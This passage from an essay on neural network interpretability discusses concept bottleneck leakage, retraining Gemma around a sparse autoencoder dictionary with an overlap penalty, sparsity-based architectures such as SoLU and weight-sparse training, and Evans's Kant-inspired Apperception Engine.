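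Adding those activations may cause the network to stop using the concepts. Some leaky models hardly changed their answers when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concept scores. He fixed this with an extra training loss that penalises any mistakes the network still makes when every concept is set to its true value. The hybrid model then responded to corrections and predicted the concepts about as well as the model without leakage.

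The extra loss even worked on an ordinary network that was not trained to predict concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 of its neurons and repeatedly set them to the true values of the 22 attributes during training. The network learned to use these neurons as the attributes. When he did not set them, they still tracked the attributes fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. This basis was imposed, because the neurons came to stand for the concepts only through how he set them during training.

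He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the second part of each model. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.3 of the five with the model without leakage. Two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.5 with each other, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with that model. This suggests that the better hybrid uses the concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage. It doesn't show that the concepts account for most of the hybrid's decisions, since 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones.

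The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, so most of the gap of 26 percentage points must come from information outside the list, and we can't tell from the 22 scores what that information is. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the model without leakage offers the same partial explanation and is much less accurate. That is a good reason to prefer the hybrid as a classifier. But its answers can bypass the chosen concepts, and anyone who wants to understand the 500 other activations must again look for features in them.

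We learn more about ordinary networks when a bottleneck fails than when it succeeds. If a network does much worse when limited to 22 attributes, ordinary networks probably rely on something those attributes leave out. If it does just as well, the attributes are sufficient for the task, but an ordinary network could still be doing it in another way.

### Retraining a language model around a dictionary

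Nobody could write a list of concepts long enough for a language model, but researchers can use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead. If they insert the autoencoder into the model, later layers receive only its reconstruction of the original activations. The researchers can then freeze the dictionary and train the rest of the model to work with it. Chen, Engels and Tegmark showed in 2025 that a model trained this way can still predict text well.

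*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) added a requirement that the directions be nearly perpendicular, so that changing one latent would disturb the others less. Suppose the reading for each feature is how far the activation extends along its direction. If two directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), adding 1 to the first feature also raises the reading for the second by 0.6. If they were perpendicular, the second reading would stay the same.

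They started with a public dictionary of 65,536 latents for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 20 active at a time, and retrained it on mathematics problems using the loss

‖**x̂** − **x**‖ / ‖**x**‖ + λ Σ (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ)²

where the sum runs over pairs of different directions. The first term is the relative reconstruction error, and the second penalises overlap. A space of 2,304 dimensions can't hold 65,536 perpendicular directions, so the penalty can only reduce the overlap. They then froze the directions, put the autoencoder into Gemma, and adjusted the model around it using the same problems. They did this four times, once without the overlap penalty and three times with penalties of increasing strength.

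The four versions did not differ significantly on a standard test of school mathematics. They scored slightly below published results for models with about three times as many parameters. These comparisons show that the overlap penalty did little harm to performance, but they don't measure the harm from forcing everything through 20 latents. With the strongest penalty, the model used about a third fewer latents than with no penalty.

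To test their control over the model, Miller and colleagues found latents for 12 men's names and swapped one for another in 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. In every version, the old name almost always disappeared and accuracy on the problems was similar. When they repeated the test on Llama 3.2 1B, the new name again appeared more often with stronger penalties.

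The evidence that the swaps changed nothing else is weaker. With the strongest penalty, 77.3% of the original answer remained after the swap, compared with 76.3% without a penalty. With the two milder penalties, the figure was only 74.6% and 73.0%. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that changing a name shouldn't affect the arithmetic, so a harder test would change something the answer depends on.

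In one case, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one whose description was about aquarium capacity or the number of fish. The model correctly answered a problem about writing letters, but named Aquaman as the writer. Miller and colleagues think the model fitted the new concept to its context. The latent could also represent the string "aqua", much as the coffee latent responded to "coffin". Building a dictionary into a model guarantees that later layers depend on the dictionary's directions, but not that people have named those directions correctly. The overlap penalty also did not make the latents easier to describe. A language model matched descriptions to the right text between 37% and 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the four versions did not differ significantly.

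This design comes closer to meeting the conditions for a unique description than an ordinary autoencoder. Later layers receive exactly what the dictionary rebuilds, so there is no leftover error. They receive only the sum of the active directions, though, so if two codes gave the same sum, nothing later in the model could depend on which one the encoder had used. With 20 active directions, the coherence condition rules this out if every pair of directions overlaps by less than 1/39, or about 0.026. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap in a dictionary of this size must be at least 0.020, which doesn't rule out meeting the condition. But the penalty acts on the total overlap, which can be low even when a few pairs are above the limit.

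Even a unique description would apply only to the retrained model. Gemma performed about equally well after adapting to each of four dictionaries with different amounts of overlap, so its performance can't show which one, if any, matches the features it had before retraining. Miller and colleagues found that the latents they examined kept the same meanings in all four versions. But they had started every version from the same public dictionary, so this agreement is weak evidence that the meanings belong to Gemma.

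### Networks designed to be sparse

Other designers require sparsity but let the network learn its own units. Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt called SoLU, in which neurons with large values suppress the others in their layer. It multiplies each neuron's value by its share in a softmax, a formula that gives the largest value most of the weight. If two neurons have values of 4 and 1, their shares are about 0.95 and 0.05, and their outputs are about 3.81 and 0.05. The ratio between them rises from 4 to about 80.

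This made more neurons respond to a single understandable property. But the network could still pack many features into the small outputs, which a later rescaling of the layer could make large again. Barez and colleagues call this "smuggling". Like leakage, it lets a network meet the designers' requirement in one place while the information travels by a route they didn't control.

Weight-sparse training limits the connections throughout a network. After each training step, it keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. In the sparsest networks, fewer than 1% of the weights remain. Each neuron then receives input from far fewer others, and researchers can isolate small circuits for particular tasks. Replacing a circuit's activations with their averages removed the network's ability to do the task, while doing the same to everything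 outside the circuit preserved it.

Sparser networks perform worse, though a larger network can recover some of the loss. The method also needs much more computing power than ordinary training, and researchers have struggled to keep networks understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Commercial language models have many billions of weights. The small circuits show that a network can do these tasks simply, but an ordinary network may do them in a more tangled way because nothing in its training rewards simplicity.

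Sparse attention gives slightly better evidence about ordinary networks, because researchers can add it to a language model that has already been trained. Attention is the step in which a model draws on information from other words in the text, usually a little from every one. After further training with a penalty on these links between words, each part of the attention mechanism draws on only a few words, yet the model performs almost as well as before. Barez and colleagues suggest that many of the original links were redundant. This seems likely, though the model could also have learned to do without them during the further training.

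Some designers change the basic operations as well. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the single number on each connection with a learned curve. Researchers can look at these curves and sometimes replace them with formulas, and they have recovered known equations from physics this way. Nobody has convincingly shown that the method works for large language models.

### Kant's conditions as a program

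These designs all take their terms from a list, a dictionary or a preference for sparsity, but the Apperception Engine takes its terms from Kant. Evans began with six basic relations between the things a program senses and used them to define Kant's categories.

| Basic relation | Categories defined from it |
|---|---|
| One thing is inside another | A container is a unity of pens if it holds all the pens, a plurality if it holds only pens, and a totality if it holds all the pens and nothing else |
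| One attribute is less than another | An attribute has reality if some other attribute is less than it, and is a negation if none is |
| An attribute belongs to an object | The object is a substance, and the attribute is an accident |
| One state follows another | The earlier state is a cause, and the later one depends on it |
| Two states occur together | States that all occur together form a community |
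| Two states exclude each other | None directly: possibility, actuality and necessity depend on whole theories |

A state is possible, for example, if it occurs in some theory that makes sense of some series of readings. It is necessary if it occurs at every moment in the best theory of every possible series.

Evans uses these definitions to answer Kant's question about our right to use the categories. He argues that we can have experience only if we use the basic relations to connect what we sense. The categories then apply by definition, so we are entitled to use them. The argument depends on the choice of these six relations, which Evans justifies on the grounds that they are a minimal set from which to construct space and time. But a minimal set need not be the only one, just as a plane has more than one basis.

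Evans's definition of cause also seems too broad. If a clean jumper becomes dirty, its being clean counts as a cause of its being dirty, because it came first. Evans requires a rule behind every such change, for example that clothes become dirty when their wearer wallows in mud. Under that rule, the mud is the cause, but the definition doesn't refer to the rule.

The requirement for a rule is one of the unity conditions. The conditions also require everything to lie within a single space and every concept to appear in a constraint such as "every sensor is either on or off". They let the program represent two states as incompatible only if it has an either–or judgement that excludes one of them. Some Kant scholars think that to perceive a change, we need only believe that some rule explains it. But Evans requires the program to find the rule, since otherwise it couldn't predict anything.

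In one test, he gave the program 50 noisy readings from two light sensors, one reading at a time. It had to decide whether each reading belonged to the same moment as the one before or to the next, so there were 2⁴⁹ possible combinations, or about 560 trillion. It also had to sort the shades of grey into concepts and find rules for how they changed. It sorted the shades into two concepts, which we can call "on" and "off", and invented a third sensor for which it had no readings.

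| Moment | First sensor | Second sensor | Invented sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

The program placed the three sensors in a ring and found two rules: a sensor that is off comes on at the next moment, and the "off" state passes to its neighbour. The invented sensor explains where that state goes when both real sensors are on. Because the unity conditions also require every judgement to be based on something perceptible, the program made up shades of grey for the invented sensor too.

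This illustrates well how concepts could help to constitute objects, since the readings arrived without a division into moments and the program had to supply one. But the unity conditions alone did not lead to this theory, because they also allow one that puts every shade under the same concept, so nothing ever changes and no rules are needed. To avoid such theories, Evans made the program favor finer distinctions as well as shorter theories. He says Kant gives no guidance on this choice. These preferences do the same job as the sparsity penalty in an autoencoder.

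The program's concepts are easier to check than a language model's, because the program writes its rules in explicit symbols and predicts from them. But it can handle only small, simplified worlds. It needs the whole series of readings at once and would have to build a new theory for each further reading. It can't represent gradual changes, such as water filling a container, and its logic lacks several of Kant's forms of judgement. Evans also left out Kant's requirement that things existing at the same time affect one another, because including it would have made any theory very hard to find.

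The program departs most from Kant in its input. Each reading comes with the name of the sensor that produced it, so the input already establishes that there are two lasting objects. On Kant's account, the mind has to work this out. A language model receives no such labels for the objects its text describes, but its rules, if it has any, are implicit in its weights. Evans doesn't see how a system with only implicit rules could check that it satisfies the unity conditions, and his program gives researchers no way to check this in a language model from outside.
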